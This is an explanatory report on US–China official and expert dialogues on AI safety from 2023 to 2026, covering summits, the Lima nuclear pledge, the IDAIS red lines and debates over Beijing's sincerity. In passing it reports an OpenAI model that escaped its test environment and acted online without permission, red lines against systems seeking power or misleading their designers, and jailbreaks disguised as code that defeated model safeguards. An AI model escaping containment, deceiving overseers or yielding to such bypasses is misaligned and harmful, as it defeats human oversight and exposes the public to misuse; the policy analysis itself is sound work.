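# China Analysts on the Case For and Against US–China AI Safety Cooperation

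## Official US–China contacts on AI risk, 2023–2026

The United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence systems. Since late 2023, officials of the two governments have met a few times to discuss the dangers of the technology, and the results have been brief. Western analysts of Chinese technology policy interpret the meetings and their results very differently because they disagree about whether, and on what terms, the United States should work with Beijing on AI safety while the two countries compete.

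One camp wants limited exchange now, arguing that some dangers, such as a model that helps a terrorist group make a pathogen, threaten both countries whoever is ahead. The other camp wants Washington to apply pressure first by restricting China's access to technology and protecting the American lead, and to talk later from a stronger position, if at all. Semafor reported after President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 that the division does not follow party lines, and even those who see value in a channel with China are wary of trusting it.

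A few terms recur throughout the debate. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Export controls are the US rules that limit China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Track I talks are official talks between governments. Track II talks, such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, are unofficial talks between scientists, scholars and former officials. Only Track I talks can commit the governments, although nothing the two countries have agreed on AI so far has the legal force of a treaty.

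### Bletchley and Geneva

China joined these discussions through the AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, at the invitation of Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, represented China, which signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories accepted that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether by intent or by accident, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns, but they took on no specific obligations.

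Sunak's invitation to China had annoyed part of his own party. Liz Truss, his predecessor, wrote to ask him to withdraw it. She argued that Beijing treats AI as a means of state control and a tool of national security, and that Britain should work on the subject with its allies. Sunak replied that any serious AI strategy had to include at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. The American debate is much the same, and Bletchley did little to settle it. The declaration required nothing of its signatories, so it could not show whether China would keep a promise that required it to give something up. The organizers also limited China's participation. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading AI companies on a plan for testing models before release.

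Two weeks later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. Expectations for the summit had been modest, and *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023) listed AI among the subjects on which it had a welcome outcome.

The talks took place once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the White House's National Security Council, led the American side with Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. American officials told reporters beforehand that they wanted to compare views on the risks of advanced AI and would not negotiate over US restrictions on technology.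 The Chinese side wanted to raise those restrictions.

Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the two governments' summaries of the discussion, which are friendly in tone but less so in substance. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive", the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", and both signaled interest in continuing. The White House also said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector and said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI worldwide.

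American accounts since then have been harsher than the American readout. Scott Singer (2026), an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, wrote ahead of the May 2026 summit that previous dialogues had ended in failure. In the most widely circulated account, the Americans came to discuss technical risk, while the Chinese government sent diplomats who used the time to complain about chips. This account comes from the US side, and there is no comparably detailed Chinese account. The Chinese readout confirms the complaint about restrictions but does not support the idea that China had no interest in the risks. Washington had also ruled out Beijing's main item before the talks began.

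*A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 briefing from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, instead faults both sides for sending the wrong people. It argues that the channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington in January 2025 because foreign-policy generalists ran it and neither side's technical agencies were responsible for it. The briefing describes the staffing correctly, but its claim that staffing ended the channel is harder to test. New administrations drop much of their predecessors' diplomacy anyway, and the one firm result of the Biden period, six months after Geneva, also came through ordinary diplomacy.

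### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the commitment in their readouts in matching terms, and added a vaguer sentence about developing military AI in a prudent and responsible manner. In mid-2026, Asia Society called the nuclear commitment the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

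The commitment to human control is narrow because it covers only the decision to launch nuclear weapons. It does not cover software that might shape that decision, such as early-warning systems that alert a president to an attack or tools that rank the options. Nor does it cover conventional weapons or cyber operations. Neither government defined "human control", so giving a person four minutes to approve a machine's recommendation would arguably qualify. The commitment also has no provision for verification, or checking that the other side is complying. Such a provision would be difficult to design because it would require each country to open its nuclear command system to its main rival.

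Whether Lima is a model or a special case depends on why it was possible. On a hopeful reading, it suggests that patient work on one precise sentence can succeed where a broad agenda fails. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same pledge for their own arsenals, and in May 2024 an American official was still publicly urging China and Russia to match it. China did so six months later, while relations were bad and export controls were in force.

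Skeptics can reply that the sentence required no concession from either side. Neither leader wanted to let a machine make a launch decision, and each would have kept humans in charge without a statement from the other. Governments also own all nuclear weapons, so the two presidents can speak for their countries' entire arsenals. Frontier AI differs on both counts, because its developers have strong reasons to press ahead and are mostly private firms. Asia Society also stresses this contrast in ownership with earlier strategic technologies, though for a different purpose. The skeptics seem to be right about frontier models. Lima is a more useful precedent for military uses of AI, where the state is again the owner and both sides fear an accident.

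### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Official contact on AI then lapsed for well over a year. It revived at least partly because the American company Anthropic gave a limited set of users access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a specialist forum from Stanford University's DigiChina, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says the release turned "abstract, feel-good governance language" into a harder discussion of cyber vulnerabilities. White House officials said that models like Mythos made a channel of communication with China essential, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*.

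Before the summit, the Chinese government suggested a formal mechanism for AI talks led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Liao Min, a Chinese vice-minister of finance. According to the same report, expectations were low because neither ministry specializes in AI. Under the proposal, officials who negotiate tariffs would take over a subject that diplomats had handled in Geneva.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, reported China's account that the two leaders had constructive exchanges on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on it. For some time, the American side offered only spoken remarks. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, observed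 that Beijing had announced the dialogue without a time frame and that the United States had issued no similar statement. Semafor quoted Bessent as telling CNBC that the two countries would work out best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". That aim is much narrower than managing the risks of frontier AI in general. It also concerns third parties rather than the two governments, which probably made it easier to state.

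Bessent had the President's confidence and ran the trade negotiations, so choosing him gave the dialogue access to the President but not technical expertise. The US body that knows the most about testing frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small part of the Commerce Department. It has voluntary testing arrangements with the leading companies but no power over what they release. In April the White House had pushed out the center's new head four days after he started. Asia Society finds a similar gap in China, where many ministries have a claim to oversee AI but none has a clear mandate to evaluate frontier risks. On this analysis, the two delegations could agree to compare testing methods without having anyone present who can explain a test and also has the authority to act on the result.

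### September 2026: New York and Washington

Reuters reported on 21 July that an official AI dialogue was in preparation. Asia Times surveyed Chinese state media and commentators, who attributed the American interest to fear that China was gaining the upper hand and pointed to the AI partnerships with 28 countries that Beijing had announced in Shanghai that month. Some Americans attribute China's interest in talks to a fear of falling behind the United States.

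The first session took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, during a round of trade talks. He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. The official Chinese report, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI, at the end. Four days later, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesman for China's commerce ministry called the session the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. That description does not count the Geneva talks, and it places AI in the trade track.

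At the session, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. The Americans had also kept chips separate from safety before Geneva, but this time the Chinese side kept talking.

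Xi's state visit to Washington followed on 23–25 September, and for the first time both governments put something about frontier AI in writing. The seventh item in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) is an agreement to establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), appeared late on 25 September. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), it lists a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, meeting next by November, and a channel for "SI incidents".

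The two documents match on all the important points but differ in terminology. The White House said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese ministry's English text uses "AI" throughout. The label itself is unimportant, but the discrepancy is a small reason not to treat either government's summary as a record of what both accepted.

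Neither text explains how the incident channel would work. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would be serious enough to use it, or what each side would have to tell the other. The comparison with the Cold War "red telephone" therefore overstates what the texts set out. The Chinese list also says, outside its eight items, that the two militaries agree to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. That memorandum might matter more than the AI channel if an AI failure looked like an attack.

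Jeffrey Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, written for Carnegie a few days later, judged the visit a failure of priorities. That week, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after one of them broke out of its test environment and acted on the internet without permission. Trump hosted a state dinner at which the heads of AI companies sat with Xi, but according to Prescott, neither leader said or did anything of consequence on AI safety. On 22 September, the day before the state visit began, Trump had told the United Nations that his country "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. After the meetings, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Prescott argued that if a worse incident comes before any restraint is in place, people will remember the summit as a fatal blunder.

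Prescott criticized the channel most, saying it might be no more than an understanding that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart would pick up the phone. Citing *WIRED*, he added that if it was meant as something more formal, it lacked either Trump's approval or an explicit Chinese commitment. The point about China's commitment looks too strong, given that China's foreign ministry had published its agreement to establish a channel on 26 September. The rest of his criticism holds up, because an agreement to have a channel, with no threshold for using it, leaves most of the substance to be agreed later. The Chinese list also doesn't support Trump's remark about China's position, since it shows Beijing agreeing to new talks, not to leaving things alone.

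Other observers were more positive. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought the steps important because standing working groups could keep disputes from escalating. They differ from Prescott partly in what they compare the outcome with. Two matching written commitments were progress compared with the record since Geneva, but very little compared with what the AI companies were disclosing that week.

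### November 2026: the dialogue and Shenzhen

In prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. In the next round, he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the countries in the speech, carried in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These expectations were much more ambitious than his line in May about nonstate actors, but they were one side's forecast. A week later, the public statements still did not reveal who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert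 Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

On Monday 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, this time including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese firms rent computing power. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later. Their public positions differed, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) indicates. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to address security risks together and keep AI under human control.

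The most striking result was announced orally the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, has his full remarks, which contain two different commitments. One covers any military decision, while the other, which Bessent gave twice in slightly different words, covers only "major" military actions or operations. The broad version would forbid weapons that navies already use, such as ship-defense guns that can fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. What the narrow version would forbid depends on which actions count as major.

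The Reuters report bases its account of the agreement solely on a television interview with Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and cites no written statement by either government. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work in practice. If Bessent's account is right, the two countries have gone well beyond their Lima agreement, extending it from nuclear weapons to military force in general. But the Lima agreement is recorded in two matching texts, while the evidence for the military commitment at Shenzhen is Bessent's interview. Xi's general call for human control is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm it.

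Less is known about the dialogue's own agenda. In the Reuters report of the CNBC interview, Bessent counts the military understanding among the trip's major achievements. The report does not mention the exchange on testing models before release that he had forecast ten days earlier, or any progress on the incident channel. Bessent did say that American companies must keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, with the tariff cuts and the trade truce still unsettled. The AI dialogue grew out of the trade consultations, and the same American official leads both, so a dispute over tariffs could easily stop it.

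## Unofficial expert dialogues and the evidence on Beijing's concern

Officials held no formal talks on AI risk in the two years between the Geneva talks and the Beijing summit, but Chinese and Western experts kept meeting. In most of their Track II dialogues, a nonprofit, university or think tank raises the money, picks the subject and invites the guests, usually with a partner institution from another country. The guests, who may include company executives, speak only for themselves, so they can try out ideas that a serving diplomat would need permission to raise. Some dialogues publish nothing, while others end in a joint statement that participants sign as individuals. The organizers then try to get its ideas to people in power by briefing officials or through participants who already advise their governments.

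The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have issued a statement after each of their five meetings. Professors Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing started the series in October 2023, according to *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a news item from Tsinghua's institute AIR. A Western group, the Safe AI Forum, organizes the meetings with various partners. In 2024 the forum was a "fiscally sponsored" project of FAR.AI, an American safety research nonprofit, meaning that FAR.AI handled the forum's donations.

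Accounts differ on where the first meeting took place. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, says in its newsletter AI Safety in China that it was held at Ditchley Park, a country house in Oxfordshire. That fits the organizers' name for the meeting, IDAIS-Oxford. Some press reports say Bletchley Park, probably because the British government held its summit there a few weeks later.

### The Beijing red lines

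The second meeting took place at a Beijing hotel on 10 and 11 March 2024, with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading Chinese research institute, as co-host. The statement's 24 signatories included Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The other Chinese signatories included Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean with influence in policy circles. British government officials also signed.

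In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories proposed five limits and described the list as incomplete:

- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or build another system as capable as itself, unless people explicitly approve and help.
- No system should act to gain undue power or influence.
- No system should make it substantially easier to design weapons of mass destruction, or break the treaties against biological and chemical weapons.
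- No system should be able to carry out, on its own, a cyberattack that does serious financial or comparable damage.
- No system should be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines.

Three of the five concern what a system can do, even if it never does it. That makes them stricter than a ban on misuse, and in principle a laboratory could test for these abilities before releasing a system. The fifth matters to the others because a model that can hide its abilities makes every other test unreliable. But "undue" and "substantially" are open to interpretation, and the signatories set no measurable thresholds.

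To enforce the lines, they wanted governments to register models and training runs above a certain size or ability, so that each state could see the most advanced AI within its borders and stop dangerous systems from spreading. National rules would follow a common global standard, and a country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross a line, through testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. The signatories also asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

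On the second day, the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but FAR.AI is connected with the hosts, and its account neither names nor quotes any official. The account shows little more than that the ideas reached people in government, which is the first thing a Track II meeting has to achieve.

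The companies' conduct is easier to check. Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance both signed, though neither had previously voiced major worries about frontier risks. Concordia noted at the time that their signatures did not commit their firms to anything. In November 2026, according to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". That would not necessarily cross the first red line, which allows self-improvement with human approval and help, but it moves toward what the line was meant to prevent. Even the strongest Chinese supporters were cautious about funding. Later in March 2024, Zhang Hongjiang, the Beijing Academy's founding chairman, warned that AI could lead to human extinction and suggested spending at least 10 or 15 percent of research budgets on safety, although the statement he had just signed asked for a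 third.

### Venice, Shanghai and London

The third meeting, in Venice from 6 to 8 September 2024, was about enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be nearing a red line. A developer whose model passed one would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the system is safe. Independent auditors would examine the safety case. National safety authorities would report incidents to one another and plan jointly for emergencies.

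They also called for research into verification, so that one state could eventually check another's claims about its AI. The methods they listed were independent audits, software logs of what a developer did, and mechanisms built into AI chips. Verification is the hardest problem in any US–China agreement, and none of these methods was ready to use.

The Venice participants presented their work to a group that included former heads of state. Ya-Qin Zhang, who helped found the series, said afterwards that many governments, "including China", had used IDAIS statements as a reference when making policy, but he gave no example. FAR.AI reported the remark in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). One possible example is the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026, which resembles the Venice proposal on incident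 reporting. But hotlines between rivals are a much older idea, and neither government has credited the scientists.

The Shanghai meeting of 22–25 July 2025 turned to deception by AI systems and to misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. TMTPost, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that Hinton and more than 20 other experts signed the statement. It also reported that Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, one of China's most senior regional leaders, met guests of the World AI Conference that week, including Hinton, who talks openly about AI escaping human control.

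The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. Its participants warned that, on current trends, non-state groups with little technical skill could acquire some government-grade cyberattack methods within a year. They asked countries to work together against the spread of AI-assisted hacking and biological misuse. A month later, Scott Bessent gave much the same reason for opening official talks. The scientists may have helped, but the appearance of Claude Mythos Preview that April would have pushed officials the same way without them.

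IDAIS is one of several channels, including another on AI and national security. R. David Edelman, who has taken part in that one for seven years, discussed it with Ryan Hass in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), along with shared worries about AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks. After a channel has run that long, both sides have people who already know each other's vocabulary when official talks restart, though it cannot make either government want an agreement.

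### What Chinese leaders say, and to whom

These dialogues are much more useful if the Chinese scientists who attend them hold a view that the leadership shares. A lot of American thinking about AI depends on whether the leadership does share it. Derek Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) describes an argument often heard in the AI industry that America must slow down but cannot do so unless China does, and that China won't. Thompson adds that people who make this argument often begin by saying they are not experts on China.

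Ryan Fedasiuk, an American analyst of Chinese technology policy, has called Beijing's concern about AI risk performative. If he is right, Chinese officials talk about danger to gain standing abroad or encourage restraint in others, with no plan to restrain themselves. Statements at international conferences can't refute this, because officials would make the same statements if their concern were performative. What officials tell their own bureaucracy is better evidence, and what the state funds or requires is stronger still.

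Official language on AI risk within China has become stronger. Matt Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found that safety was rising among Beijing's priorities but was still tied to geopolitical rivalry and technological progress. In July 2026, Xi Jinping asked the World AI Conference to strengthen awareness of risk and keep AI "safe and controllable". A commentary on the speech from the state news agency Xinhua, *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), interprets this as a call for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Risk was the second of Xi's four points, and the first was openness and innovation.

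The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI, cites the speech in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). It also cites one that Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang gave at Davos in January 2025. Both speeches had foreign audiences, so they are weak evidence against Fedasiuk's argument.

A November 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, is stronger evidence of Beijing's concern. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet of such authority. Some readers take the article as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and it does not call for slowing down. Still, *Qiushi*'s main readers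 are Party officials, so it is hard to see whom the article would be trying to impress if the concern were insincere.

AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects similar comments by Chinese foreign-policy experts from around the time of Trump's visit in May 2026. Fu Ying had urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference that February. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called a sweeping US–China framework "unrealistic" and asked for narrower measures, such as exchanges on how to evaluate models and joint or parallel exercises for an AI emergency. Xiao also warned that one side might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security, warned that losing control of AI could set off nuclear, biological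 and financial crises.

None of these experts decides policy, and some may have mixed motives. The blog essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls it plausible that some Chinese experts speak about safety partly to join a global class of farsighted technologists, but quite unlikely that they do so mainly to deceive foreigners.

### Control of society and control of the machine

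Another objection is that Beijing's worries about AI differ from those of Americans. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Channing Lee (2026) argues that Americans debate safety against speed, while the Chinese government weighs control against speed. By control, Lee means the party's hold over information, data and social order. Lee works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, which promotes American technological strength, but Lee's main evidence comes from China.

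In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk. He started with political security, warning that hostile forces could use fake video and automated accounts to divide the public, and that a convincing fabrication about a senior leader might cause unrest. He proposed stronger party leadership, tighter management of data, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but not slowing AI down. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), Catherine Thorbecke likewise argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart.

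The two kinds of worry are harder to separate because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A promise to keep AI *anquan* can cover a model that escapes human control, a leaked database or output that mocks a leader. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns Western researchers that China's idea of safe AI differs fundamentally from theirs. Lee similarly asks whose control Xi means when he calls for "human control."

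Still, the two concerns overlap. A government that fears losing its grip on society has good reason to fear software that nobody can control, or that lets a small group shut down a power grid, so Beijing may well want to prevent those things for its own reasons. The difference matters more for remedies, since a state that sees AI danger as disorder will tend to respond with more supervision of users and companies rather than limits on its models' capabilities.

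### What China's institutions do

China has put in place some of the rules and institutions that serious concern about AI safety would require. Companies must test consumer AI products before release, and national standards now mention catastrophic risks such as loss of control. Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, covers both measures and describes a growing body of safety researchers in Chinese universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a leading research institute, has a framework for frontier risks with "yellow lines" and "red lines", based on the principle that AI's safety should improve in step with its abilities.

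The institutions most interested in extreme risk have the least power. Lee contrasts them with the Ministry of State Security and the internet regulator, which police information, and with the planning and industry ministries, which want AI used everywhere. Under official targets, adoption of AI agents and new smart devices should pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Lee argues that a catastrophe some years away is a less pressing danger for a Chinese developer than a violation involving politically sensitive content, which could jeopardize the business.

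China's AI Safety and Development Association, for example, is the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and other governments set up, and it gives foreigners a point of contact. Singer wrote in June 2025 that the government probably backed the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions, since the government's immediate priority was innovation for economic growth. Singer's assessment comes close to Fedasiuk's charge, but it applies to one body and is more than a year old.

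Research funding from 2024 supports a similar conclusion. China's main science foundation announced 25 grants of about $110,000 each and six of about $415,000 each for an entire program on AI methods. The program's section on safety dealt mostly with conventional security problems such as poisoned training data. Concordia, which has strong reasons to look for good news, concluded that the foundation had not yet made AI safety a substantially higher priority. These figures are too old to describe current spending.

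Safeguards on some Chinese models have also been weak. China Media Project reported getting past those on DeepSeek's website within minutes, and asked why a country so keen on AI regulation should trail on something so basic. Lee's account suggests that the rules have mostly been about something else. Weak safeguards don't prove indifference, however. In March 2024 a mostly Chinese team reported that requests disguised as computer code defeated the defenses of every model it tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, more than 80 percent of the time. DeepSeek reportedly tests its own models for frontier risks but does not publish the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether its safety program is serious or token.

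### The reaction to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing frontier AI development in an essay that raised the question of whether Beijing would give anything up for safety. The Chinese foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and Global Times called it a "Cold War script". Some Americans concluded that China had rejected cooperation on safety altogether.

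Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, think this misreads the reaction. Amodei had also asked for tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs, so that American companies could keep their lead over China while slowing down. The official replies focused on those requests and on his description of the Communist Party, and barely mentioned slowing down. Earlier that summer, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had said that safety might require a slowdown. Chinese media covered some of these statements, but the government did not comment.

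The comparison supports their reading, but Amodei's essay also drew much more attention in the United States than the earlier appeals, so Beijing may have answered it because it was prominent. Ignoring a proposal also doesn't show that a government is open to it.

Sheehan and Zhuang found that Chinese commentators outside government, like skeptics in the American debate, doubted Amodei's motives or doubted that a slowdown could work. In private, some influential members of China's AI policy community told them of growing concern about frontier risks and interest in pacing as one response. Sheehan and Zhuang do not claim that the wider community has embraced pacing. Private remarks from unnamed people are weak evidence, but they would probably be the first sign of a shift in elite opinion, and the *Qiushi* article had appeared only days before.

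Kyle Chan's *How China became climate-pilled* (2026) uses climate policy to suggest how concern about AI safety might turn into action. Chinese policymakers came to believe in the late 2000s that climate change was real and serious, and Chan argues that AI safety likewise has to become a domestic priority and not a foreign demand. On that view, combining a slowdown with new export controls is close to the worst way to make the case. But climate policy also reduced China's dependence on imported oil and gave it world-leading battery and solar panel industries. Better testing of AI models might bring Chinese companies some similar commercial benefit by making foreign customers trust them, but it would be much harder to win domestic support for slower development.

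## The case for limited exchange, and what could go wrong

The argument for limited exchange begins with harms that cross borders, and it does not depend on Beijing agreeing to slow down. In *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (QOSHE, 2026), Christina Knight and Scott Singer imagine someone using AI to engineer a dangerous pathogen or attack power grids and hospital networks. The attacker could live in either country or neither, and could use either country's models.

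A rival's unsafe model is partly one's own problem, particularly if anyone can download it, as is the case with almost all Chinese models. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview with his colleague Hass, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution warns of "safety arbitrage", meaning that attackers will look for the least restrictive model in either country. Strict safeguards on American models would do little good if a Chinese model of similar ability had weak ones.

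Two further claims are more open to dispute. One is that Americans can share some of what they know about making models safe without losing much of their lead. The other is that a government has less reason to cut its own precautions if it can see its rival taking some. But seeing more could also have the opposite effect, since American officials who found that Chinese testing was limited might decide they had to hurry.

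### AI safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan (2026) makes the fullest version of the argument in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. He thinks mutually binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now and treats them as a bonus. Under his proposal, each country would reduce the risks of its own AI for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. The most important decisions would be domestic. Talks between the two countries would aim to make the systems built in both safer and to let each side know what precautions the other is taking.

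Sheehan argues that each country could learn from the other. American researchers have worked longer on testing models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or deliberately evading a human operator. China has four years' experience of applying detailed AI rules, including mandatory registration and testing of models. Sheehan thinks the United States could learn from how Chinese regulators apply these rules, though he does not want it to copy the rules themselves, many of which conflict with free speech.

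Sheehan accepts that learning how to test for an ability can come close to learning how to build it. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he argues, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody can measure safety in percentages. But if American companies already use the technique, only China gains capability from sharing it. Sharing still makes sense when the technique reduces a danger that would also reach Americans, such as an engineered pandemic. It makes much less sense when the technique fixes faults that mostly harm a Chinese company's own customers. Where direct technical exchange looks too risky, Sheehan would have the two sides discuss their general approach to testing.

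Limited exchange does not require trust. The Americans do not have to believe Chinese officials who say that they take a risk "very seriously" and are testing for it. But Sheehan argues that over the course of a dialogue, it often becomes clear whether the other side has thought hard about a risk and worked on safeguards. Talks can build confidence that the other side understands a risk, but not confidence in its intentions. This is a more modest and realistic goal than trust. Sheehan concedes that understanding does not guarantee action, and officials who understand a danger may still lose the argument at home.

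Talks also give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities, according to former American officials interviewed by Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The Chinese side would presumably learn similar things from the Americans' questions.

### What the two sides would exchange

Other supporters of limited exchange differ mainly over what the two countries should share. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, would start with how to test models for extreme risks. The two sides could compare how they organize "red teams", the testers who try to make a model misbehave before its release. But they would not explain how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. American officials would consult the AI companies beforehand to avoid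 giving away secrets. Singer thinks this conversation has become possible since 2024 because Chinese institutions now do comparable work. Shanghai AI Laboratory ran its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to his company's.

Chan proposes an emergency hotline, common nonbinding guidelines for releasing frontier models, and limited sharing of information about attempted misuse. That information could include the attackers' prompts, the model's answers and the type of group behind the attempt. It would help companies recognize attacks already tried elsewhere. But sharing the prompts is hard to reconcile with Singer's limits, because a prompt that got past one model's safeguards may well work on another.

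In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) focus most on the form of the talks. They want technical experts from government agencies to meet regularly and compare methods, without either side making its actions conditional on the other's. The short agenda covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and unreliable AI in critical infrastructure. The experts would also discuss how to secure open models, but the US would not press China to stop releasing them. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls and Chinese access to the strongest American models out of the talks.

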